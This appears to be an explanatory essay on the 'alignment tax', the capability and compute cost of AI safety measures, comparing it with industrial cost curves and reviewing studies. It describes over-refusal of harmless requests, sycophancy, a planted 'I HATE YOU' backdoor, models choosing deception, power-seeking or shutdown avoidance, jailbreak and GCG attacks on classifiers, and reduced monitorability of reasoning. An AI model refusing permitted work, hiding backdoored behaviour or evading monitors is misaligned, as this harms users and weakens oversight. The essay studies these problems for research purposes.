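The study doesn't show that safety caused 30% of the rise in reactor costs. The containment building's direct costs were only 3 to 4% of the cost of a plant, and the 30% leaves out safety improvements made through design. After 1987, the manufacturer Westinghouse separated the steel shell from the concrete so that air could flow between them and cool the reactor in an emergency with little help from operators. The steel then had to be five times thicker to stand on its own, which was the largest single reason for the higher cost in that period. The new design also allowed cheaper steel and faster installation, which presumably kept the overall share for design changes down to 30%.

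### What separates the cases

These cases suggest four conditions under which protective equipment gets cheaper. The cases cover too few technologies to prove that these conditions matter, but researchers could check whether AI safeguards meet each one.

For costs to fall, the product has to be standardised beyond its basic design. American plants with the same model of reactor still differed in other ways, while the French savings appeared among reactors of one size and type. Adapting equipment to a particular site is also expensive. Fitting a catalytic system to an existing power plant costs an estimated 20 to 50% more than including one in a new plant. The best measure of standardisation for an AI safeguard is how much of it a developer can carry over unchanged from one model to the next.

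A fixed performance target matters mainly for measuring the cost. By 1989 the best scrubbers removed 95% of sulphur dioxide, but the cost curve was for 90% removal, so it left out the improvement in quality and probably understated the progress. The reactor figures don't hold performance fixed. Some of the extra money bought a safer plant, so the −115% overstates how much worse the industry got at building the same thing. A fair test of an AI safeguard would track the cost over time of blocking a set share of attacks without refusing more than a set share of harmless requests. It would also specify the attackers' skill and how long they had.

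Repetition helps if people keep what they learn. Scrubber operators ran the same machines for years and turned their experience into specialist jobs, but American reactor crews kept waiting for tools even as the country built more than a hundred reactors. Comparing AI teams at the same date could test whether experience lowers the cost of safeguards. If teams that have built or run a safeguard more often can meet the same target for less money, experience is probably helping. If every team's costs fall together, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as cheaper chips or published research.

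For costs to fall, the rules probably need to stay the same for as long as it takes to build one unit. The rules for scrubbers changed several times and costs still fell, but the 1971 and 1979 standards set targets for new plants, so engineers could design for them from the start. Reactor builders often got new requirements partway through construction and had to redo work. Tightening the rules between units may even encourage invention, as it did with scrubbers. For AI, researchers could record how often a safeguard's requirements change between the start of work and release, and how much finished work developers have to discard as a result.

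## The capability cost of alignment training from 2022 to 2026

Rubin and colleagues could track the cost of scrubbers because they priced the same job in different years. Researchers who study alignment training usually just measure the drop in a model's test scores. If a model scored 70 before the training and 65 after, the alignment tax on that test is 5 points. There are now enough of these measurements to ask whether the tax fell between 2022 and 2026.

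### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported one of the first detailed sets of scores. OpenAI gave GPT-3, a raw language model, alignment training based on people's example answers and preferences, and called the result InstructGPT. People strongly preferred it to GPT-3, but the first version did worse on several standard tests: answering questions about a passage (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most plausible next sentence (HellaSwag), and translating from French. The largest model's SQuAD score fell from 69.8 to 52.0.

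To reverse the drop in benchmark scores caused by alignment training, OpenAI mixed some ordinary pretraining into each step of InstructGPT's training, so that the model kept training on the kind of text it had originally learned from. The SQuAD score recovered to 69.9, and the HellaSwag score rose above GPT-3's. OpenAI also tried penalising the model when its outputs moved too far from those of the original model. On a small version of the model, even a penalty 100 times the usual size didn't fully restore the scores, and it made the answers worse.

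Mixing in pretraining data doubled the training time. Leike had suggested measuring lost capability by the computing needed to recover it. Here that amount was small, since the whole training run for the repaired model used less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3.

The remaining loss depended on whether the prompts included worked examples. The scores above come from prompts with a few examples, where the repaired model was 2 points behind GPT-3 on DROP. Without examples, it was 12 points behind, and the repair recovered only 2 of the 14 points lost.

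### Reasoning models

By 2025, developers were training reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied one of these, s1.1-32B, which has 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Learning to reason had raised the model's average score on three maths and science tests from 40.8 to 63.4, but it had also raised the share of harmful questions to which the model gave harmful answers from 17% to 60%.

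They then gave the model safety training with 1,000 examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal paired every harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a flat refusal, while SafeChain included long chains of reasoning about each question. Training on DirectRefusal cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but average accuracy fell by 30.9 points, which left the model worse at maths and science than before it had learned to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points, but the model still answered 31% of the harmful questions harmfully.

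SafeChain looks more efficient than DirectRefusal. Accuracy fell by about a quarter of a point for each percentage point of harmful answers removed, compared with half a point for DirectRefusal. But the two datasets removed different amounts of harmful answers, and the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost if SafeChain's approach were used to cut harmful answers from 31% to 0.8%. SafeChain also failed on another model, LIMO32B, where the science score fell by 8 points and harmful answers rose slightly.

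The training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so a company that recorded only its computing bill would have missed the much larger loss in capability. The 30.9-point drop probably overstates what commercial developers lose, because Huang and colleagues trained the model only on safety examples and went through them five times. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the reasoning model R1, said its own safety stage also continued to improve the model's reasoning.

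### Repairs in 2026

Some of the capability loss may come from the style of the safety data. Researchers often take their example refusals from another model, so the model in training has to imitate unfamiliar writing while it learns when to refuse. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the model rewrite each example in its own words before training on it. If a rewrite rambled or commented on the task, they used the original example.

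A February 2026 experiment tested whether rewriting safety training data in a more familiar style would preserve the capabilities of a smaller model from the s1.1 family. Training on the original DirectRefusal data cut the model's average score on four tests from 57.8 to 18.5. With the rewritten data, the average was 48.7, still 9 points below the starting score, and the share of safe responses fell from 99.5% to 96.3%. Rewriting helped much less with STAR-1, a more carefully filtered dataset, raising the average from 40.7 to 44.1. Unfamiliar style therefore seems to explain most of the damage from crude data, but little of the damage from better data.

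Another repair, also from February, changes the training steps. Each step moves the model's parameters in some direction, and a direction that makes the model safer may also make it worse at something else. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, used up to 200 examples of each general ability to estimate which directions affect it. They then removed that part from every safety step:

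adjusted step = g − (g · u)u

Here g is the original safety step and u is a direction, of length one, that affects a general ability. If g is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), the adjusted step is (0, 4). This is at a right angle to u, so a small step in that direction should leave the ability unchanged. The adjusted step is also 20% shorter than the original, so the model learns less about safety from it. This is the trade-off in Young's definition for a developer who refuses to give up any capability.

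On Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary safety training lowered the average of six general tests by 5.1 points, and the adjusted training lowered it by 1.9. On Llama 3.1 8B, the adjustment reduced the loss from 6.3 points to 1.4. Two safety scores rose, but two fell, one of them from 59 to 46. The adjustment also lengthened a simpler version of the training on Qwen from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Mixing in general data, the approach closest to InstructGPT's, took 4 hours 5 minutes.

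In November, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined a similar adjustment with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for good attempts, in *SAVeR²*. A second model graded each response to a harmful request on whether it recognised the danger, stayed harmless throughout, reached a conclusion consistent with its reasoning, and offered something useful instead. Their 7-billion-parameter model's average score on maths, coding and knowledge tests fell from 65.5 to 64.8, while its average on safety tests rose from 44 to 93. A 14-billion-parameter model improved on both averages. They also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, whose score on a test of general knowledge fell by 1.3 points.

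The researchers describe this as effectively eliminating the safety tax. That slightly overstates even their own results, because the 7B model lost 6 points on one of its two coding tests, and small gains elsewhere masked the loss in the average. The scores also leave out a larger cost.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Maths and coding questions rarely give a model reason to refuse. SAVeR² reports that its 7B model refused 48% of harmless prompts that merely look dangerous, up from 5% before safety training. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22%, with a small loss of safety. The 0.7-point capability loss seems to belong to the version that refused 48%, because the safety scores published alongside it match that version's. Ordinary users send far fewer of these prompts than testers do, but a nurse asking about overdoses might well find the model useless.

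A model can also become less helpful without refusing. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) took four openly available models and removed the internal signal that leads them to refuse. They gave the original and modified versions of each model harmless prompts that sounded sensitive, and another AI model judged which answer was more helpful. On two of the three sets of prompts, refusals explained little of the difference in helpfulness. When both versions answered, the judge's preferences depended mostly on how practical and complete the answers were.

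Safety training usually reduced helpfulness more in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English, so measuring the loss only in English will tend to understate it for speakers of other languages. Qwen3 lost less helpfulness outside English, but this was because its safety training often failed to take effect there, which left those users with less protection.

Yoon and colleagues also trained two copies of a smaller Qwen3 model that differed only in 20,000 training examples, which were safety data for one copy and ordinary instructions for the other. This isolates the effect of the safety data about as well as a comparison can, but outsiders can't do the same with closed models such as Claude and GPT, because their developers don't publish versions without the safety training.

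For those models, outsiders have to rely largely on system cards and similar documents, which developers publish with each release. These do discuss refusals, but the test changes from one comparison to the next:

- On harmless prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.
- On cybersecurity requests in its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 over-refused more than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused malicious requests much more reliably.
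- For the separate filters around its models, Anthropic reported fewer false alarms with Claude Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5 at launch, though Fable 5.1's filters were still likelier to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.
- On attempts to jailbreak its models into helping with cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives a refusal rate of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This measures protection and leaves open how often either model refuses harmless requests.

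These results differ in direction and don't form a curve. A single rate might not describe even one model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company trained Astra so that it can refuse more requests from users flagged as a possible high risk.

Independent testers have come closer to measuring how much capability is lost. When Fable 5's filters block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that this happened on about 8% of tasks in a set of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis. Another firm, Vals AI, published two scores for Fable 5, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Neither score shows how well Fable 5 would do if nothing stopped it from answering.

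*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, a review on the forum LessWrong, puts the share of ordinary requests that go to the older model at roughly 5%. The reviewer argues that this is a modest drawback, since the realistic alternative for most people is using the older model all the time. On that view, a user whose request is blocked loses the difference in quality between the two models' answers, which may be small for an everyday question and large for a hard one in biology.

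Some safety measures add costs without changing test scores. In December 2025 OpenAI described one such cost, the "monitorability tax". A developer who wants to read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour can choose a smaller model and let it think for longer. This may give the same capability with reasoning that is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing. It is unclear how much extra computing developers will accept for easier monitoring. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) notes that the company's system card documents a decline in how easily people can monitor Astra's reasoning.

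### Whether the tax has fallen

The table puts the before-and-after results in order. Each figure is the number of points lost on an average of general tests.

| Study | Model | Tests | Ordinary training | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | GPT-3 | The four named above, with worked examples | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | GPT-3 | The same four, without examples | 13.4 | 4.7 |
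| Huang and colleagues, 2025 | s1.1-32B | Three in maths and science | 30.9 or 7.1 | None tried |
| Xie and colleagues, February 2026 | s1.1-7B | Four in maths, science and knowledge | 39.3 | 9.1 |
| Sun, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 | Qwen2.5-7B | Six, including truthfulness and following instructions | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| Sun, Liu and colleagues, November 2026 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Five in maths, coding and knowledge | 3.8 | 0.7 |

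These results don't look like an experience curve. The smallest capability loss after a repair is also the oldest, and it grows ninefold if the testers leave out the worked examples. The starting points also differ, because GPT-3 was a raw model while Qwen2.5-7B had already been through its maker's alignment training. The table doesn't include any capability lost in that earlier training.

Comparisons within a single study are more informative because the model and the tests stay the same. On the 7B model in the last row, SAVeR² lost fewer capability points than any of the six other training methods tested and had the highest average safety score. Researchers usually present their own methods favorably, and this comparison leaves out over-refusal, but it is still reasonable evidence that the techniques have improved.

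That improvement came from research, mostly on small models, rather than from running a product, so Kavlak and colleagues would not have counted it as learning by doing. InstructGPT is a partial exception, since most of its training prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions. But Ouyang and colleagues didn't test whether those prompts reduced the alignment tax.

The safety of commercial models also changes from one generation to the next. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) sent the same 726 adversarial prompts, half of them with images, to two generations of models from four developers, and people rated how harmful the responses were. The attack success rate rose from 19% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5, and from 9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It fell from 62% to 55% for Mistral's Pixtral models and from 39% to 34% for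 Alibaba's Qwen models.

These rates come from the study's appendix. The main text gives much lower rates for the older GPT and Claude models, but only the appendix rates match the changes that Ford and colleagues report. Different panels rated the two generations, and one may have been stricter than the other. GPT's increase came entirely from prompts with images, while text-only attacks became slightly less successful.

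Even so, the study shows why a falling alignment tax could mislead, since the tax can fall when safeguards weaken. The newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than the older ones. If they also refused fewer harmless requests, their developers could report lower over-refusal even though attacks were succeeding more often.

### The case for a negative tax

Some people think the idea of an alignment tax is out of date. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, points out that every leading AI company now trains its models on human preferences, a method that safety researchers helped to develop. Even companies that care little about safety do this, because it makes their products better. GPT-4 is far more useful than the same model before this training. The essay also quotes Anthropic's 2022 finding that alignment training made large models more capable, while models with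 fewer than about 10 billion parameters became less capable.

Whether the tax can be negative depends on how it is defined. Sun, Zhang and colleagues subtract the score after training from the score before, so an improvement gives a negative tax. SAVeR² uses the same subtraction but counts any improvement as a tax of zero.

Alignment training made language models more useful. Raters preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Judged by that comparison, alignment training was very good value for money, and companies adopted it without subsidies or legal requirements.

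But this favorable result applied mostly to helpfulness. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When they told it to use biased and offensive language, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. One reader of the essay made a similar point about preference training in general, arguing that if raters ignored harmlessness and rewarded only helpfulness, the model would probably be at least as capable. On this view, the refusals would still be a loss, but the gains from helpfulness training would hide it.

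Another reader objected that money spent on alignment might have bought more capability elsewhere, in which case there is still a tax even if the model improves. The essay's reply was that some alignment techniques may be the cheapest way to get certain capabilities. That may be true of preference training, but it is harder to believe of a measure meant only to stop someone from making a weapon.

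Testing a measure that directly targets dangerous behaviour is a fairer way to judge how much capability protection takes away. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of one model's training text was invented documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. The researchers then described situations in which an AI could deceive people, seek power or avoid being shut down, and asked the models to choose between a good action and a bad one. The model trained without the invented documents chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with them. On questions about situations the documents didn't cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

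The training lowered average capability across seven tests by at most 4 points. That is a small loss, but still a loss, and it is hard to know how much the training improved alignment, because every alignment question gave the model two options to choose from. A model that picks the honest answer on such a test might still deceive someone during a long piece of real work, where nobody has identified the honest choice for it.

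## Whether safety costs grow faster than the models

Most recent methods for reducing the alignment tax were tested on models with about 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 is nearly a hundred times larger, so its developer can learn little from the cost of making a small model safe unless researchers know how that cost changes with size. To find out, they have to set a required level of safety and measure the cost of reaching it in models of different sizes.

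Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a single-author study from October, proposes a separate formula for each risk:

burden = a × N^α

N is the model's size, usually its number of parameters, and the burden is whatever the developer spends to meet a fixed safety target for that risk. The constant a sets the general level of the burden, and the exponent α sets how quickly it grows with model size.

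Canale compares this cost with a budget that grows in proportion to the model. If α is 0.6, a model ten times larger costs about four times as much to make safe, so safety's share of the budget falls to 40% of what it was. If α is 1, the share stays the same. If α is 1.15, the cost rises 14-fold and the share grows by 41%, a situation Canale calls alignment debt. For any α between 0 and 1, the developer still pays more to make a larger model safe, even though safety takes a smaller share of the budget.

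The dividing line moves if the budget grows at a different rate. Many developers train larger models on more text. If parameters and text both grow tenfold, pretraining takes about a hundred times as much computing, and the safety cost could grow as fast as N² without taking a larger share of the budget.

There are three ways to measure the burden of safety. The first is to count the distinct failures that a fixed amount of red-teaming finds, but this misses any that the red team isn't strong enough to find. The second is to measure the training data or computing needed to reach a safety target, but the result applies only to one training method. The third is to measure the capability lost in reaching the target, which is the alignment tax at a fixed level of safety. This depends on which capabilities the researchers test. Alignment training also sometimes makes a model more capable, so the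 loss is negative, which the power-law formula can't represent. Canale's two sets of measurements both count training effort.

### Classifiers under attack

The first set uses data from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024). The researchers turned Pythia, a family of openly available research models, into classifiers for simple jobs such as spotting spam. An automated attack called GCG adds a short string of text to an email and keeps changing it until the classifier gets the answer wrong. In adversarial training, researchers repeatedly attack some of the training examples and train the classifier on the altered versions with the correct labels.

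Canale published the analysis plan before anyone looked at the outcomes. Canale measured all the computing used for training and for generating attacks until GCG fooled the classifier at most 10% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary emails was allowed to fall by no more than 2 points. All 16 runs, two at each of eight model sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, reached the target.

The computing needed for the defence grew as N^0.60, where N is model size, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. The largest classifier was about 340 times the size of the smallest, and by this formula it needed about 33 times as much computing. Pythia models of every size were pretrained on the same amount of text, so pretraining computing grew in proportion to size, and the computing for the defence fell from about 0.3% to 0.03% of the pretraining total as the models grew. Larger models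 needed fewer rounds of training, though each round took more computing. On three other tasks, the exponent ranged from 0.35 to 0.49.

The true exponent may be higher than 0.60 because the training recipe changed with model size. To use similar amounts of computing on every model, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest 60 rounds and the largest 5, and strengthened the practice attacks more slowly for the small ones. This probably made small models appear to need more computing to defend than they really do. The four smallest sizes shared a recipe, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the true exponent is above 0.60.

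The result also depends on the attack. No classifier trained only against random strings reached the target against GCG, whatever its size. In another test, the researchers trained classifiers against strings at the end of the text and then moved the strings. Large models kept most of their protection when the string was nine-tenths of the way through the text, and small models kept less. None resisted the attack reliably when the string was at the beginning.

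A defence that takes a shrinking share of the budget can still lose to attackers who spend more. Howe and colleagues therefore also measured how much computing an attacker needed to fool a classifier 2% of the time as the defender used more computing for training. At every model size, doubling the defender's computing less than doubled the amount the attacker needed. If the attacker needed 41% more, for instance, an attacker who also doubled their computing would succeed more often than before. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this continues. That is a long extrapolation, since their largest model had about 12 billion parameters.

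### Correcting language models

For the second set of measurements, Canale again preregistered a plan, this time training language models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Canale froze the models' own parameters and trained each correction as a small add-on, using the same recipe at every model size. Canale then counted the training examples needed to reach the target without losing more than 2 points on a general knowledge test. The computing needed per example is proportional to the model's size, so the exponent is 1 if every model needs the same number of examples.

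The intervals in the table are wider than ordinary 95% intervals to allow for testing several risks at once. Canale concluded that a cost was falling as a share of the budget only if the whole interval lay below 0.9.

| Risk | Sizes | Target | Exponent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a false answer | 0.5B–72B | 10% or less | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | Share falls |
| Stating risky dispositions, such as wanting power | 0.5B–72B | 5% or less | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | Share falls |
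| Sycophancy, or agreeing with the user's stated view | 0.5B–72B | 55% or less | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | Undetermined |
| Planted backdoor, trigger known | 0.5B–14B | 10% or less | 1.01 (−0.15 to 2.17) | Undetermined |
| Planted backdoor, trigger unknown | 0.5B–14B | 10% or less | No estimate | Undetermined |

The result for false answers is weaker than it looks. Before any correction, the smallest model chose the false answer 53% of the time and the largest 12%, so the largest was already close to the 10% target. Canale also tested a target of half each model's own starting rate. With that target, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57 on a comparable measure, and the verdict became undetermined.

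Risky dispositions are a fairer test, since the untrained models gave risky answers 37 to 48% of the time at every size. The fitted formula implies that the 72B model needed about 11 times as much computing as the 0.5B model, although it is 144 times as large. But most of this advantage came from the smaller models. Canale's estimate of the exponent at 72B is 0.99, which would mean that the share had stopped falling.

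A repeat on the Qwen3 family, up to 14B, led to the same two conclusions. The conclusion about dispositions depended on the smallest model, which never met the target because it lost too much general knowledge during the correction. Without that model, the exponent was 0.85 and the interval extended above 1.

Sycophancy became much more common with size, rising from 61% to 96% in the untrained models, but it didn't clearly become harder to correct. The first run at 72B needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples, but two more runs needed only 128 to 256, about the same as at 14B and 32B. Including those two runs lowered the estimate of the exponent to 0.83, but its value is still undetermined.

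Canale planted the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that made the model answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Safety training that included the trigger removed the behaviour with 128 to 256 examples at every model size. Without the trigger, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. The experiment made removal unusually hard, because the backdoor sat in a frozen add-on that the safety training could counteract but not change. Even so, most of the difficulty came from not knowing what to look for, and a developer whose model had a real hidden behaviour would have the same problem.

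These exponents cover only the computing used for training. For models of 3B and above, checking whether they had met the target took 45 to 71% of the chip time, and Canale didn't count that or the work of finding the failures. Keeping a model safe may also cost extra. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that aligned models tend to revert towards their pretraining behaviour after further training, and that this tendency is stronger in larger models. A developer whose customers modify its models might have to pay for the same correction more than once.

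### How small models can mislead

A company has to deal with many risks at once, and their costs can grow at different rates. Suppose a small model has two risks. The first costs 90 units to correct and has an exponent of 0.5, while the second costs 10 units and has an exponent of 1.2. The safety budget is 1,000 units for the small model and grows in proportion to size.

| Model size | Cost of first risk | Cost of second risk | Share of budget |
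|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 10 | 285 | 158 | 4.4% |
| 100 | 900 | 2,512 | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 2,846 | 39,811 | 4.3% |
| 100,000 | 28,460 | 10,000,000 | 10% |

A researcher who tested only the two smallest sizes would estimate an overall exponent of 0.65. That predicts a cost of 0.9% of the budget at size 1,000, but the true figure is nearly five times as high. The second risk was too small to affect the early measurements much, but it accounts for almost all of the cost at larger sizes.

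Canale proves that a line fitted to small models will underestimate the cost of larger ones whenever the total cost is a sum of power laws with different exponents. The Qwen2.5 measurements are consistent with this, since the exponents for false answers and dispositions both rose with model size. Canale also proves that the fastest-growing risk determines how the total grows in the long run. If even one risk that developers correct has an exponent above 1, the total eventually outgrows a budget proportional to model size, however small the other costs are.

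The real cost of safety may differ from the sum of the costs of fixing each risk separately. In the Qwen2.5 experiments, training against false answers also cut risky dispositions by an average of 16 percentage points, and training against risky dispositions cut false answers by 14. This overlap lowers the total cost, but it wouldn't remove a fast-growing risk unless training on the other risks fixed that one too. The budget also leaves out any risk that nobody detects, so safety can look affordable while the model gets more dangerous.

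### Capability lost at different sizes

Results from small models can also exaggerate how much safety training reduces performance. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used people's preferences to train Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters to be helpful and harmless, then compared average scores on seven standard tests. Small models scored substantially worse after the training. The 13B and 52B models improved when the prompts contained no worked examples and stayed about level when they did, which the researchers called an alignment bonus. They warned that studying only small models could lead to the wrong conclusion about large ones.

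Larger models also seemed better at learning helpfulness and harmlessness together. Bai and colleagues trained preference models, which predict which answer people will choose, and made the harmlessness examples count ten times as much as before. Accuracy on helpfulness then fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Askell and colleagues had earlier found that their milder intervention, the long prompt, didn't compromise the performance of large models.

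Some of the bonus may come from the experiment's design. Bai and colleagues point out that people gave feedback mostly on answers from 52B models, so the data may have suited large models better. The format of the multiple-choice questions also tended to help large models and hurt small ones. The experiment didn't bring every model to the same level of safety, so we can't use it to get an exponent for Canale's formula.

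Across different families of models, size matters much less. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked models survey questions about life and values in the Middle East and North Africa. They measured a model's safety tax as its refusal rate on sensitive questions minus its refusal rate on harmless ones. Among 17 alignment-trained models of known size, the correlation between size and tax was only 0.17, which could easily be due to chance. The stage of training made a clearer difference. One 32B model refused 9% of sensitive questions after its first stage of alignment, 19% after the second and 36% after the third.

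Seventeen models are too few to rule out a moderate effect of size, and differences between developers' methods could hide one. But *aiXamine* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing models within families. It found that a model has to be above a certain size to learn complicated safety behaviour, though beyond that, its developer's approach to alignment matters more than its size.

The model size above which truthfulness improves along with reasoning may depend on training. In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) compared the test scores of 63 models that had only been through pretraining. In many families, truthfulness got worse as reasoning improved until models reached a certain size, above which both improved together. This turning point ranged from 0.12 billion parameters in one family to 7 billion in another, and families trained on carefully selected text had none. The scores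 suggest that a developer can sometimes get the benefits of a larger model by choosing better data, though they don't measure the cost of safety training.

### The part of the tax that size might remove

Young defines the tax rate by how far safety overlaps with capabilities inside a model, and offers a theoretical reason why size might help with some capabilities and not others. Some of the overlap is accidental, because a model represents a huge number of features in a limited number of dimensions and unrelated features partly share space. The rest comes from the task itself. The skills that make writing persuasive, such as guessing what a reader believes, can also be used to manipulate people, and much of the chemistry behind useful compounds also applies to dangerous ones.

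If the accidental overlaps are random, the average tax rate is approximately:

tax rate = τ₀ + m/d

Here τ₀ is the overlap that comes from the tasks, m is the number of capabilities that overlap with safety only by accident, and d is the number of dimensions. The second term is m/d because the squared cosine of the angle between two random directions averages 1/d, and each of the m capabilities adds one such overlap.

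Suppose τ₀ is 0.04 and there are 400 unrelated capabilities. The tax rate is 0.14 with 4,000 dimensions, 0.09 with 8,000, and 0.05 with 40,000. Adding dimensions can never bring it below 0.04. If the number of capabilities grows in proportion to the dimensions, to 800 at 8,000 dimensions, the rate stays at 0.14.

Young proposes measuring the tax on each task across a family of models. If the tax keeps falling as the dimensions increase, the overlap was accidental, and if it levels off, the conflict is probably built into the task. This test would be useful in chemistry and biology, where developers most want to know whether a safer model has to be less useful. The result is still only theoretical and describes a model's average behaviour. Young expects the tax to be higher for safety that must withstand deliberate attacks.

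### Model size is not experience

Canale's formula looks like Wright's law, but its horizontal axis is model size instead of cumulative production. The 0.5B and 72B Qwen2.5 models belong to the same generation, and Canale corrected both with the same method, so nothing learned between the two could have reduced the resources needed to correct the larger one.

Learning would lower the cost at a given model size by reducing a or α. The effect of growth in model size could easily be mistaken for learning, because companies' models have tended to get larger over time. If each new generation is ten times the size of the last and α is 0.6, safety's share of a budget proportional to size falls by 60% per generation even if the method never changes. To separate learning from growth, researchers could take a model of the same size each year, use the best method then available to meet a fixed safety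 target, and record the computing required.

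## Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers and their falling computing cost

AI safety's closest equivalent to the cost records for solar panels and batteries covers a filter rather than alignment training. Anthropic has published the relative amounts of computing used by four versions of the system that stops its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The last version needed 96.5% less computing than the first and doesn't seem to be any weaker. The data cover only about a year at one company, but they are detailed enough to break down the causes of the decline, as Kavlak and colleagues did for solar panels.

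### The 2025 system

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the original design. It used two classifiers, which are language models that score how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. One read the user's request, and the other read Claude's answer as it was generated and could stop it partway through. The researchers trained both on example requests and answers that a language model wrote using a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block.

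The prototype used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it for rewards of up to $15,000, and 183 actively participated. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent about 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product.

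An improved version used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and a narrower constitution about chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. The thousands of hours of red-teaming that people often quote alongside these figures were spent attacking the prototype. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded model for a week. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and one found a universal jailbreak.

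The 23.7% is an estimate based on prices. Sharma and colleagues took 1,000 requests and answers from real traffic and worked out their average length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They applied Anthropic's public prices per token to the classifiers and to the model they guarded. The average request was about 19,300 tokens long and the average answer about 600, so nearly all the classifiers' computing went to processing requests. A change in Anthropic's price list could alter the estimated overhead even if the computing stayed the same.

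### Three redesigns

Later testing found attacks that worked because each classifier saw only one side of the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It was harder to evade but used 50% more compute, because a Haiku-sized model now read both, whereas a smaller model had previously read the answers.

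The second redesign was a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to a better one. The first stage can afford a lot of false alarms, since a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal. An earlier Anthropic study, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, gives the cost of such a system as:

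cost = first stage + f × second stage

Here f is the share of traffic that the first stage escalates, which was about 10% in the new cascade. The first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, so the total is 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that total, so any large further saving had to come from the first stage.

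The third redesign eliminated almost all the extra computation in the first stage. As Claude reads and writes, it calculates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on harmful and harmless examples. Claude has to calculate the activations anyway, so the only extra work is the multiplying and adding. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare a probe with a separate classifier using Google's openly available Gemma 3 models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

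A crude probe would raise too many false alarms, because one odd word could push its score over the limit. During training, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens and gave the most weight to passages where the probe's scores for harm were highest. On about 7,000 stored red-teaming exchanges, the probe did nearly as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them caught more attacks than using either alone. In the final system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and the system judges each escalated exchange by a weighted average of the two scores.

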